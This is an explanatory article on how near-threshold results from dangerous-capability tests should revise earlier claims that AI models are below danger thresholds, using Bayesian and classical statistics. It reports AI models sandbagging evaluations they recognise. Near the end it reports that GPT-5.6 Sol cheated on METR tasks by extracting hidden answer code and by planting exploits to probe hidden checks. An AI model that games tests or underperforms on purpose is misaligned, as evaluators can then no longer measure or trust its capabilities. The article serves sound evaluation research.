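# How a near-threshold test result should change an earlier claim that an AI model is below a danger threshold

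## What it means to claim that a model is below a danger threshold

AI developers test their most capable models for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. The largest developers have also stated in advance what level of such an ability would oblige them to add stronger safeguards. That level is a danger threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the principle as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should bring in stricter protection, for instance against misuse and theft.

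A below-threshold claim is a published statement that a model, or a group of models, does not reach a danger threshold. Companies make such claims when they release a model, and government institutes make them about models they have examined. A later test may give a borderline result, meaning a score so close to the level linked to the threshold that "below" and "reached" are both credible. How far the earlier claim still stands then depends first on what it covered and on how the test relates to the danger.

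### From a danger to a score

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm. Before anyone runs the model, developers and outside experts write a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and by what steps, and derive from it a threshold stated in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles such risks. A model reaches one of its biological thresholds if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

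Nobody can test that sentence directly, because the test would require novices to make weapons, so testers use a proxy task, a safer task that stands in for part of the dangerous work. OpenAI's biological tests in 2025 covered five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory processes. The company also sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level described in words. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study. The score alone does not determine the group's decision, because the group also considers how sound the test method was.

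A proxy can mislead because the same skill matters more to some attackers than to others. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno explains that a harm becomes feasible for an actor who has enough of what it requires. The actor may already have money, materials and training, and a model can supply some of what is missing. A test score therefore means little until the tester specifies which actors lack the skill it measures. Musheno cites a study in which participants wrote protocols for recovering a virus but did not produce any viruses. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet.

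More realistic tests narrow this gap but take more time and expert labour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on practice among its members, describes three common designs. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm, such as hands-on laboratory work. A threat simulation has people carry out a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and measures the model's uplift, which is how much better the people with the model do.

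Many claims that a model is below a danger threshold rest on a rule-out test, which uses a task much easier than the dangerous work itself. Any model that could do the dangerous work could also do the easier task, so testers take failure as evidence that the danger is absent. A pass removes this support for the claim but does not show that the claim is false, since a model can do the easier task and still fall far short of causing harm. The developer may then make a precautionary designation, treating the model as over the threshold because the developer cannot show that it is below. Once a test is saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate safe models from dangerous ones, it can no longer be used to rule out danger.

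Both premises of that reasoning can be false. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats yet helps an attacker in ways nobody tested. Two models can also make up for each other's gaps if one is strong on ideas and the other on execution. The premise that the model "cannot" do the easy task raises a separate problem, discussed after the levels.

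### The levels that recur

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards in place during development. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

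Anthropic currently calls its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The wording of CB-1 below follows *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, and the wording of CB-2 follows ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of changes to company documents.

| Level | Area | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat |
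| High | Cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Critical | Biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Critical | Cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
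| CB-1 | Biology and chemistry | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use known weapons with catastrophic potential |
| CB-2 | Biology and chemistry | Substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish |

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that reached certain capability thresholds needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). A model could stay on the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from those thresholds. Being "sufficiently far away" is a stronger claim than being below a threshold, so a borderline result can refute it without showing that the model has reached the threshold.

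A level's definition can also change. Until May 2026, CB-2 concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now concerns models that could replace the world's leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas, but a model might meet the old description and not the new one, so anyone comparing two claims about CB-2 needs their dates. OpenAI's levels may change too. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework that defines them.

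### What a failed test leaves open

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools, training and computing budget the testers gave it. Using these to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

Let p(s) be a model's true success rate on a task under setup s. Let A be the highest value of p(s) across all the setups open to a real attacker, and M the highest value across the setups that the testers tried. If an attacker could use every setup that the testers tried, then M ≤ A, so the test gives a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound. OpenAI's framework also treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. The inequality applies to true rates, but a measured score can be too high when a few runs happen to go well or when the answers have leaked into the training data, so high scores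 need checking too.

Weak elicitation can greatly widen the gap between M and A. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt records a success rate of 10 percent, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts and needs only one to work succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

Developers have left such gaps. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N (drawing several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers) (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but the entry gives no figure for how far the scores might have moved.

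Safety training can also hide ability, because a refusal counts as a failure in the score. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Even these tests don't set a permanent upper limit on the model's ability, since a model that fails today may pass with tools released months later. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin or giving the result a limited period of validity.

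Sandbagging widens the gap, and more effort may not fix it. A model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a test, for instance because it recognises that it is being tested. Ten attempts instead of one help little if the model underperforms in all ten. In the notation above, the success rate that testers observe under a given setup is then lower than the rate the same setup would produce in real use. OpenAI says it would look for elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging, or else work from a conservative upper bound on the model's performance. The problem remains open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists among the limitations of its case on misaligned models that they may have stronger covert capabilities, and may notice evaluations more often, than the company believes.

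### Three claims of different reach

A developer may claim that a particular model is below a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes this kind of claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it places at High rather than Critical. The claim needs tests that elicit that model's capabilities well, and a reason to think that a model that fails them falls short of the threshold. It would be refuted if the same model did what the threshold describes under any setup open to a real attacker, including one that nobody had invented when the developer made the claim.

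**A claim may cover every model tested so far.** In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Such a claim needs a list of the models and an adequate result for each, and it is false if any model on the list reaches the threshold. If each of ten models has a 5 percent chance of being misjudged, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Errors on a shared test are rarely independent. The chance of at least one error is then usually lower, but a single fault can make many verdicts wrong at once. The statement that no tested model has passed the test is weaker than the claim that they are all below the threshold, because it only describes the test records and stays true however poor the test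 is.

**No existing model reaches the level.** This claim covers unreleased models, other companies' models and versions that outsiders have modified. Tests of released models cannot establish it without a further argument that the untested models are no stronger, and a single model anywhere that reaches the level refutes it. OpenAI made a narrower claim in the 2025 framework, writing that it had no models with Critical capabilities.

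Astra, a later OpenAI model, illustrates the difference between the claims. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold. If Astra already had Critical capabilities before the August tests, then for a while "every model tested so far is below Critical" could have been true while "no existing model is Critical" was false.

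A company can also make a statement about its own prospects, which is different from all of these claims. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research, the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. It based this on the models it expects to build, not on observations of current ones. Anthropic's test report for its newest model, the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, is dated the day before and places that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements can both be true.

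### Three kinds of news

A new result on the same model is direct evidence about the earlier claim. A higher score raises the minimum capability the model is known to have. Another failure by the model adds little support for the claim if the testers repeated the old setup, and more if they tried harder than before. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the amount by which the claim's probability should change. A developer can change what users may do with a model while keeping its name, so a shared name doesn't guarantee that the earlier claim still applies. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a change in deployment, such as letting users fine-tune the model or releasing its weights (the numbers that training produces), makes the old capability report no longer reasonably applicable.

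Sometimes the new evidence is about the test. Testers may find a missing tool, a faulty scoring program, leaked answers or signs that the model recognised the test. Every claim that relied on the test then needs to be reviewed, even though no model has become more capable. Models may be more capable than they appeared if the scoring program rejected correct answers, or less capable if answers had leaked. Anthropic's admission about missing elicitation techniques was evidence of this kind and involved no new score.

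If a successor model crosses the threshold, the claim that the older model is below it can still stand, because the two models have different weights. Any continuing claim that all tested models, or all existing ones, are below the threshold no longer holds. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, Critical, compared with High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's account in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the new model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. On the same day it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in its access tier for advanced security work, which is consistent with the older model's rating still holding.

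A successor's crossing the threshold can still be a good reason to retest the older model. The reason is strongest when the successor's result owed much to new tools, better prompts or a larger computing budget, since an attacker could give the older model the same advantages. Testers can check by running the older model in the successor's setup. Retesting also makes sense when the two models differ only slightly. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures on a model that it has fine-tuned or distilled from one below High, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. If such a light modification crosses the threshold, the original was already close to it, and anyone able to fine-tune the original might get the same result. An old score near the threshold is another reason to retest because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, small benchmark gains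 there may correspond to meaningful progress toward the danger.

The retest may also strengthen the older claim. When every model fails a test, the test may be broken or impossible. A successor's genuine pass removes that doubt. It works much like a positive control, which is a system known to have the capability that testers run to confirm that the test can detect it. If the older model then fails again with the same tools and budget, the new failure is better evidence of a real limit than the first one was.

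## How to compute the update: likelihood, prior and posterior

In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A model is "dangerous" here if it has reached the danger threshold and "safe" if it has not. The odds of danger are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe, so a 10 percent probability of danger means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the evaluator's odds before counting the new result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood of a result under a hypothesis is the probability of getting that result if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is the result's likelihood under "dangerous" divided by its likelihood under "safe". A ratio above 1 raises the odds of danger, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

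### Four successes in ten attempts

Take an invented test in which a model makes ten attempts at a hacking task. A dangerous model succeeds in half of its attempts and a safe one in a fifth. Assume that every model has one of these two rates, that one attempt does not affect the next, and that the scoring is correct. If the model succeeds four times, the two likelihoods are:

- if dangerous, 210 × 0.5⁴ × 0.5⁶ = 0.205
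- if safe, 210 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8⁶ = 0.088

There are 210 orders in which four successes and six failures can occur. The likelihood ratio is 0.205 / 0.088, or 2.3. An evaluator who began with a 10 percent prior multiplies the prior odds of 1/9 by 2.3 and gets posterior odds of 0.26. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.26 / 1.26, or 21 percent.

The 210 appears in both lines, so it cancels. Each success multiplies the odds of danger by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

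| Successes in ten | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger from a 10% prior | Probability of danger from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 6% | 37% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 21% | 70% |
| 5 | 9.3 | 51% | 90% |
| 6 | 37 | 81% | 97% |

Changing one failure to a success multiplies the likelihood ratio by four. The evidence is neutral at a success rate of about 34 percent. Three successes in ten attempts therefore favour safety and four favour danger, so a single mis-scored attempt would reverse the direction of the update.

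A common error is to read the likelihood as the posterior. Four successes are 2.3 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, but the model is 2.3 times as likely to be dangerous as safe only if the prior odds were even, which gives a posterior of 70 percent. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, about 21 of the dangerous models and about 79 of the safe ones would score exactly four. A model with that score therefore has about a 21 percent chance of being dangerous. It is probably safe because safe models are nine times as common to begin with. (The likelihood of four successes from a dangerous model also rounds to 21 percent, but this is a coincidence. With a 50 percent prior, the likelihood stays the same and the posterior is 70 percent.) Whether 21 percent is high enough to call for stronger safeguards also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

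### Adding the old evidence

A below-threshold claim usually rests on an earlier test, so the calculation should include that test. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds, and the model fails all ten attempts in the old test but later succeeds in four of ten in a new one. Each failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.625, so the old result's ratio is 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.009. Multiplying this by 2.3, the ratio for the new result, gives odds of danger of 0.021. That is a probability of about 2 percent, which still strongly supports the earlier claim.

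The calculation assumes that both tests examined the same model, that the two success rates applied in both, and that the old test could have shown the capability. The last assumption often deserves doubt, because a missing tool or a faulty scoring program can produce zeros from any model. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the old test was blind in this way, whether or not the model was dangerous. A blind test always gives 0 of 10, so the likelihoods of the old result become:

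- if dangerous, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.101
- if safe, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.197

The ratio for the old result is now 0.51 instead of 0.009. Multiplying it by the new result's ratio of 2.3 gives 1.19, and the probability of danger is 54 percent.

A 10 percent doubt about the old test has this much effect because a working test would seldom have produced ten zeros, even from a safe model. The zeros alone raise the probability that the old test was blind from 10 percent to 67 percent, and the four later successes raise it to 77 percent. Even with a 1 percent initial chance of a blind test, the probability of danger is 18 percent, and with a 5 percent chance it is 44 percent. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) gives a more general treatment, using a "test sensitivity" function to represent the uncertainty in a set of tests. From the resulting distribution of danger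 estimates, an evaluator can calculate how likely the tests are to miss a system that has crossed a threshold.

More failed attempts by the model do not necessarily make danger less likely. With the same 10 percent doubt and no new test, five failed attempts in a row lower the probability of danger from 50 to 24 percent. Ten leave it at 34 percent and twenty at 48, because a working test should by then have recorded some successes even from a safe model. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a preprint submitted for publication, found a similar pattern in the testing of safety-critical software. A long run without failures may mean that the software is reliable, but it may also mean that the test cases were too easy or that the checking program missed the failures. Unless the assessor can rule out these other explanations, more tests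 without failures may eventually reduce confidence in the software.

For the same reason, an assessor can be more confident that a model is below the threshold after a few successes than after none. If the model had succeeded once in the old test, the test could not have been blind. The old result's likelihood ratio would then be 0.036, and after the new result of four successes in ten, the probability of danger would be 8 percent instead of 54 percent.

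Evaluators can also check the old test with a positive control. If the control succeeds in the old setup, most of the doubt about that test disappears and the posterior moves back towards 2 percent. If the control fails every time, the old zeros provide almost no evidence and the posterior approaches 70 percent, the figure the new result gives on its own. A control cannot expose a fault that affects only the model under test, such as a refusal or sandbagging.

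### When the success rate can take any value

A real model's success rate can be anything from 0 to 1, not only one half or one fifth, so the prior is a curve over all possible rates. Suppose that danger means a rate of at least one half. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors because updating them takes only addition. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + successes, b + failures).

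One evaluator uses a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which all success rates are equally likely. The prior probability that the rate is above the danger threshold of one half is therefore 50 percent. After four successes in ten attempts, the posterior is Beta(5, 7), and the probability that the rate is above one half falls to 562 / 2,048, or 27 percent. This equals the chance of at most four heads in eleven tosses of a fair coin.

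A second evaluator expects low rates and uses Beta(1, 4), which the first evaluator would have reached after seeing three failures. This prior gives a probability of danger of 0.5⁴, or 6 percent. The same test result updates it to Beta(5, 10). The probability of danger is now the chance of getting at most four heads in fourteen tosses of a fair coin, which is 1,471 / 16,384, or 9 percent. Both evaluators calculated correctly, but the same result lowered the first evaluator's estimate and raised the second's.

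The two evaluators disagree about the direction of the update because "dangerous" and "safe" now each cover many rates, and the likelihood of the result under each is an average weighted by the evaluator's prior. Under the uniform prior, "dangerous" includes rates such as 0.9, which would almost never produce four successes in ten, while "safe" includes many rates near 0.4, which often would. The result's average likelihood is therefore 5 percent if the model is dangerous and 13 percent if it is safe. The second evaluator's prior gives most of the weight within "safe" to very low rates, which make four successes unlikely, and concentrates the small weight on "dangerous" just above one half. The averages are then 12 percent for dangerous and 8 percent for safe.

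With more data, these two give closer answers. After 40 successes in 100, the probability of danger would be about 2 percent under the first and 1 percent under the second. The model with two fixed rates instead multiplies the odds of danger by about 4,700, because 40 successes in 100 are far more likely at a rate of one half than at one fifth. It cannot represent an AI model whose true rate is 0.4. An evaluator should therefore decide whether such an AI model counts as dangerous before doing any arithmetic, since a larger sample will not correct a poor choice of hypotheses.

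### What a clean record proves

Many below-threshold claims rest on a record with no dangerous outcomes. If each trial has probability p of a dangerous outcome, n independent trials produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For the invented model that failed all ten attempts, the exact formula gives a bound of 26 percent.

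The bound is a classical confidence bound, which means that if the true rate were above 26 percent, fewer than 5 percent of ten-attempt tests would come out clean. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 26 percent, since calculating that probability would require a prior. The bound also applies only to the tasks and setup tested, so the objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities still applies.

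Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint that reports no peer review, works out how much a clean record should change someone's odds. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur compares a riskier hypothesis, under which each prompt draws a harmful output with probability p₁, with a safer one under which the probability is p₀. For n prompts and no harmful outputs, the likelihood ratio is

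Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, the value of a clean record depends heavily on how common the harm would be. When the test must distinguish a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.07, which favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of nearly 14. For rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, so the clean record barely shifts the odds. Moving the odds tenfold towards safety takes 458 prompts in the first case and 4,602 in the second. Rarer harms therefore need far larger tests, and the rarest may need more trials than anyone can run.

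Kaur also shows that one harmful output among many trials can favour the safer hypothesis. If the harmful output rate is 1 percent under the riskier hypothesis and 0.5 percent under the safer one, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs under the riskier hypothesis and between two and three under the safer one. A single harmful output is then almost 7 times as likely under the safer hypothesis. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the expected number is below one under both hypotheses, and a single harmful output is 1.54 times as likely under the riskier one. When the safer rate is half the riskier one, a single harmful output favours the safer hypothesis if the number expected under the riskier hypothesis is above about 1.4.

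That result concerns how often harm occurs. A danger threshold may instead depend on whether a model can do something at all, and then a single reproduced success can be very strong evidence. If testers would wrongly report such a success only 1 percent of the time, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 100. Kaur warns against comparing a likelihood ratio for whether a model can do something with one for how often harm occurs, as if they measured the same thing. When testing whether a model has a capability, the main worry is a false positive, caused for example by a leaked answer or a scoring error.

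The same formula covers skilled testers who adapt their attacks. Suppose a red-team campaign would elicit harm from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. One campaign that finds nothing gives a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. In Kaur's example of 0.1 percent against 0.05 percent, matching that ratio would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, all without harm. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of safe models, even five separate campaigns that find nothing would be weaker evidence than the single campaign in the first case. A test therefore needs to separate dangerous models from safe ones as well as succeed often against the dangerous ones. Evaluators need a positive control to estimate the success rate against dangerous models, and Kaur says that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the result.

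Counting trials correctly matters just as much. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials. Fixed prompts can overlap too. If a test set groups 520 prompts into families of ten similar ones, and responses within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the set provides about as much information as 274 independent prompts. Kaur's harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates, so the formulas are more dependable than any conclusion about a particular test set.

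### Testing whether a capability is absent

An evaluator who does not want to choose a prior can use a classical test instead. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe one in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which the machine-learning conference ICML listed in 2026. The listing gives no track, so it is unclear what review the paper received. They require positive evidence to conclude that a capability is absent. Their one-sided test starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at least some safety limit p₀. The evaluator rejects that assumption only if the observed number of successes would be improbably low if the true rate were p₀.

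In the running example, p₀ is one half. A model at that limit gets four or fewer successes in ten attempts 38 percent of the time, far above the usual 5 percent standard, so four successes don't show that the rate is below one half. It gets two or fewer 5.5 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the standard, and one or none 1.1 percent of the time, which meets it.

A test of ten attempts also has low power, meaning a low chance of reaching the conclusion when it is true. A safe model with a success rate of one fifth scores zero or one only about three times in eight, so the test would fail to show that most such models are below the limit. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

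Sequential testing can reduce the number of attempts needed. The evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after each attempt and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit. For error rates of about 5 percent in each direction, the standard limits are 19 and 1/19. In the running example, seven failures in a row are enough to declare the model safe, and four successes in a row are enough to declare it dangerous. Four successes spread through ten attempts give a ratio of 2.3, which is between the limits, so testing continues. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

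They also give corrections for testing several capabilities at once, since each extra test is another chance of a false conclusion. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and an overall limit of 5 percent, each test must meet a standard of 0.5 percent. Only a result of no successes in ten attempts would then meet the standard. Choosing which of several tests to report requires a similar correction.

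### The worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs

Engineers who assess nuclear and automotive software also get results that depend on the prior, and some of them use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor may be willing to say "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below this level" but have no grounds for specifying a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the assessor finds the one that gives the least favourable posterior and reports that posterior.

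Applying the method to the running example shows how much the answer can depend on unstated assumptions in an ordinary prior. Suppose the assessor asserts only a 90 percent probability that the model's success rate is at most one fifth, and danger means a rate of at least one half. After four successes in ten, the worst prior puts the remaining 10 percent at exactly one half, the dangerous rate that best fits the result. It puts the 90 percent at the lowest rate the assessor allows, where four successes are least likely.

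| Lowest success rate the assessor allows | Highest probability of danger after four in ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 0% | 100% |

The top row reproduces the first calculation because the safe rate is fixed at one fifth. In the bottom row, the assessor's 90 percent could all be assigned to the hypothesis that the model never succeeds. A single success rules that hypothesis out, which is why the result can reach 100 percent. An assessor who finds 100 percent absurd needs a further assumption, such as a reason to think that harmless models occasionally succeed.

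Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a fatality would support 95 percent confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. A classical calculation requires 275 million. An assessor who was 90 percent sure beforehand that the car was a hundred times safer than a human would need 69 million, while one who was 10 percent sure would need 476 million. The conservative method can therefore require either more or less testing than the classical one. They also warn that the worst prior for one question may be too optimistic for another, so an assessor has to search for the worst prior again for each claim.

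The method can include doubts about whether the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses a reactor safety system and suggests that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In an example from Salako and Zhao's work on correlated tests, 100,000 clean tests support a 99 percent bound of 0.0047 percent on the failure rate if the tests are independent. The bound rises to 10 percent if the assessor allows a 0.35 percent chance that successive outcomes are positively correlated.

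### A bad result after a clean record

Software engineers have also asked how much a long record without failures should count after a failure occurs. For an AI model, the equivalent of that failure is a success at a dangerous task after a run of failed attempts. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this for a reactor protection system. The operators wanted 99 percent confidence that the system would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This takes 4,602 demands without a failure, starting from a uniform prior.

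After engineers fix the fault behind a failure, a regulator might ask the system to pass the original test again from the start. This gives no credit for the earlier clean running, but it also ignores the failure. In Littlewood and Wright's calculation, a system that fails once needs 6,635 demands in total, whenever the failure occurs. It would need 6,634 more clean demands after a failure on the first demand and 5,635 more after a failure on the 1,000th, so starting again would be too lenient in both cases. After a failure on the 4,602nd demand, it would need only 2,033 more.

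The answer changes if the requirement concerns future operation instead of a bound on the failure rate. Suppose the regulator wants about a 99 percent probability that the next 46 demands will pass without failure. This also takes 4,602 demands if none fail, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the 4,602nd demand, the system must pass another 4,627, slightly more than in the original test. Littlewood and Wright prefer this form of requirement for safety-critical systems because it addresses what users care about and because any failure makes the next test harder. Their model assumes that repairing the fault leaves reliability unchanged, so it does not cover a repair that introduces a worse fault.

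Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, a manuscript that names no journal, repeated this calculation with worst-case priors. In one version, the total after a single failure rises from 9,229 demands to 52,320. In others, no amount of later failure-free running is enough, because the assessor's stated beliefs never ruled out a system that was too unreliable. In those cases, the assessor needs another kind of evidence.

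These totals do not carry over directly to AI models, because the reactor tests used demands drawn at random from a realistic picture of future use, whereas testers of dangerous capabilities choose tasks by hand. The objection to starting afresh still applies, so all the results have to stay in the calculation. Suppose a developer counts two or fewer successes in ten as a pass. A dangerous model from the running example passes 5.5 percent of the time. If the developer discards each bad result and runs the test again, up to ten runs in total, the model has a 43 percent chance of passing at least once.

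The weight an old record deserves also depends on whether the system has changed since. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim of human-level safety, before its makers released a new version. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can transfer the whole record and require no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80 percent it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor has no reason to trust the new version apart from its comparison with the old one. An extremely long record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one, because it makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

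## GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: how the choice of tasks, runs and scoring changes the evidence

The calculations so far began with a score, such as four successes in ten attempts. That score depends on which tasks the evaluators choose, how many runs they make and what they count as a success. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing only the scoring rule raised the result from about 11 hours to more than 270.

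### What a time horizon measures

The result is in hours because METR grades models by the length of the tasks they can do, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has a roughly even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people it times have little background on the task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

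To estimate a horizon, METR sets the model 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a human completion time, which comes from timed attempts or from an expert's estimate. The model tries each task several times, and METR marks every run as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 10 hours and a β of 0.6, a model should succeed on 80% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 10-hour tasks and 30% of 40-hour tasks. The 40-hour figure is an extrapolation, because METR's suite contains no task that long.

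Task difficulty for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even if we know that a model's horizon is a tenth of the danger threshold, we don't yet know how much the model must improve to reach it.

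### One set of runs, three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of checks. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

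| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

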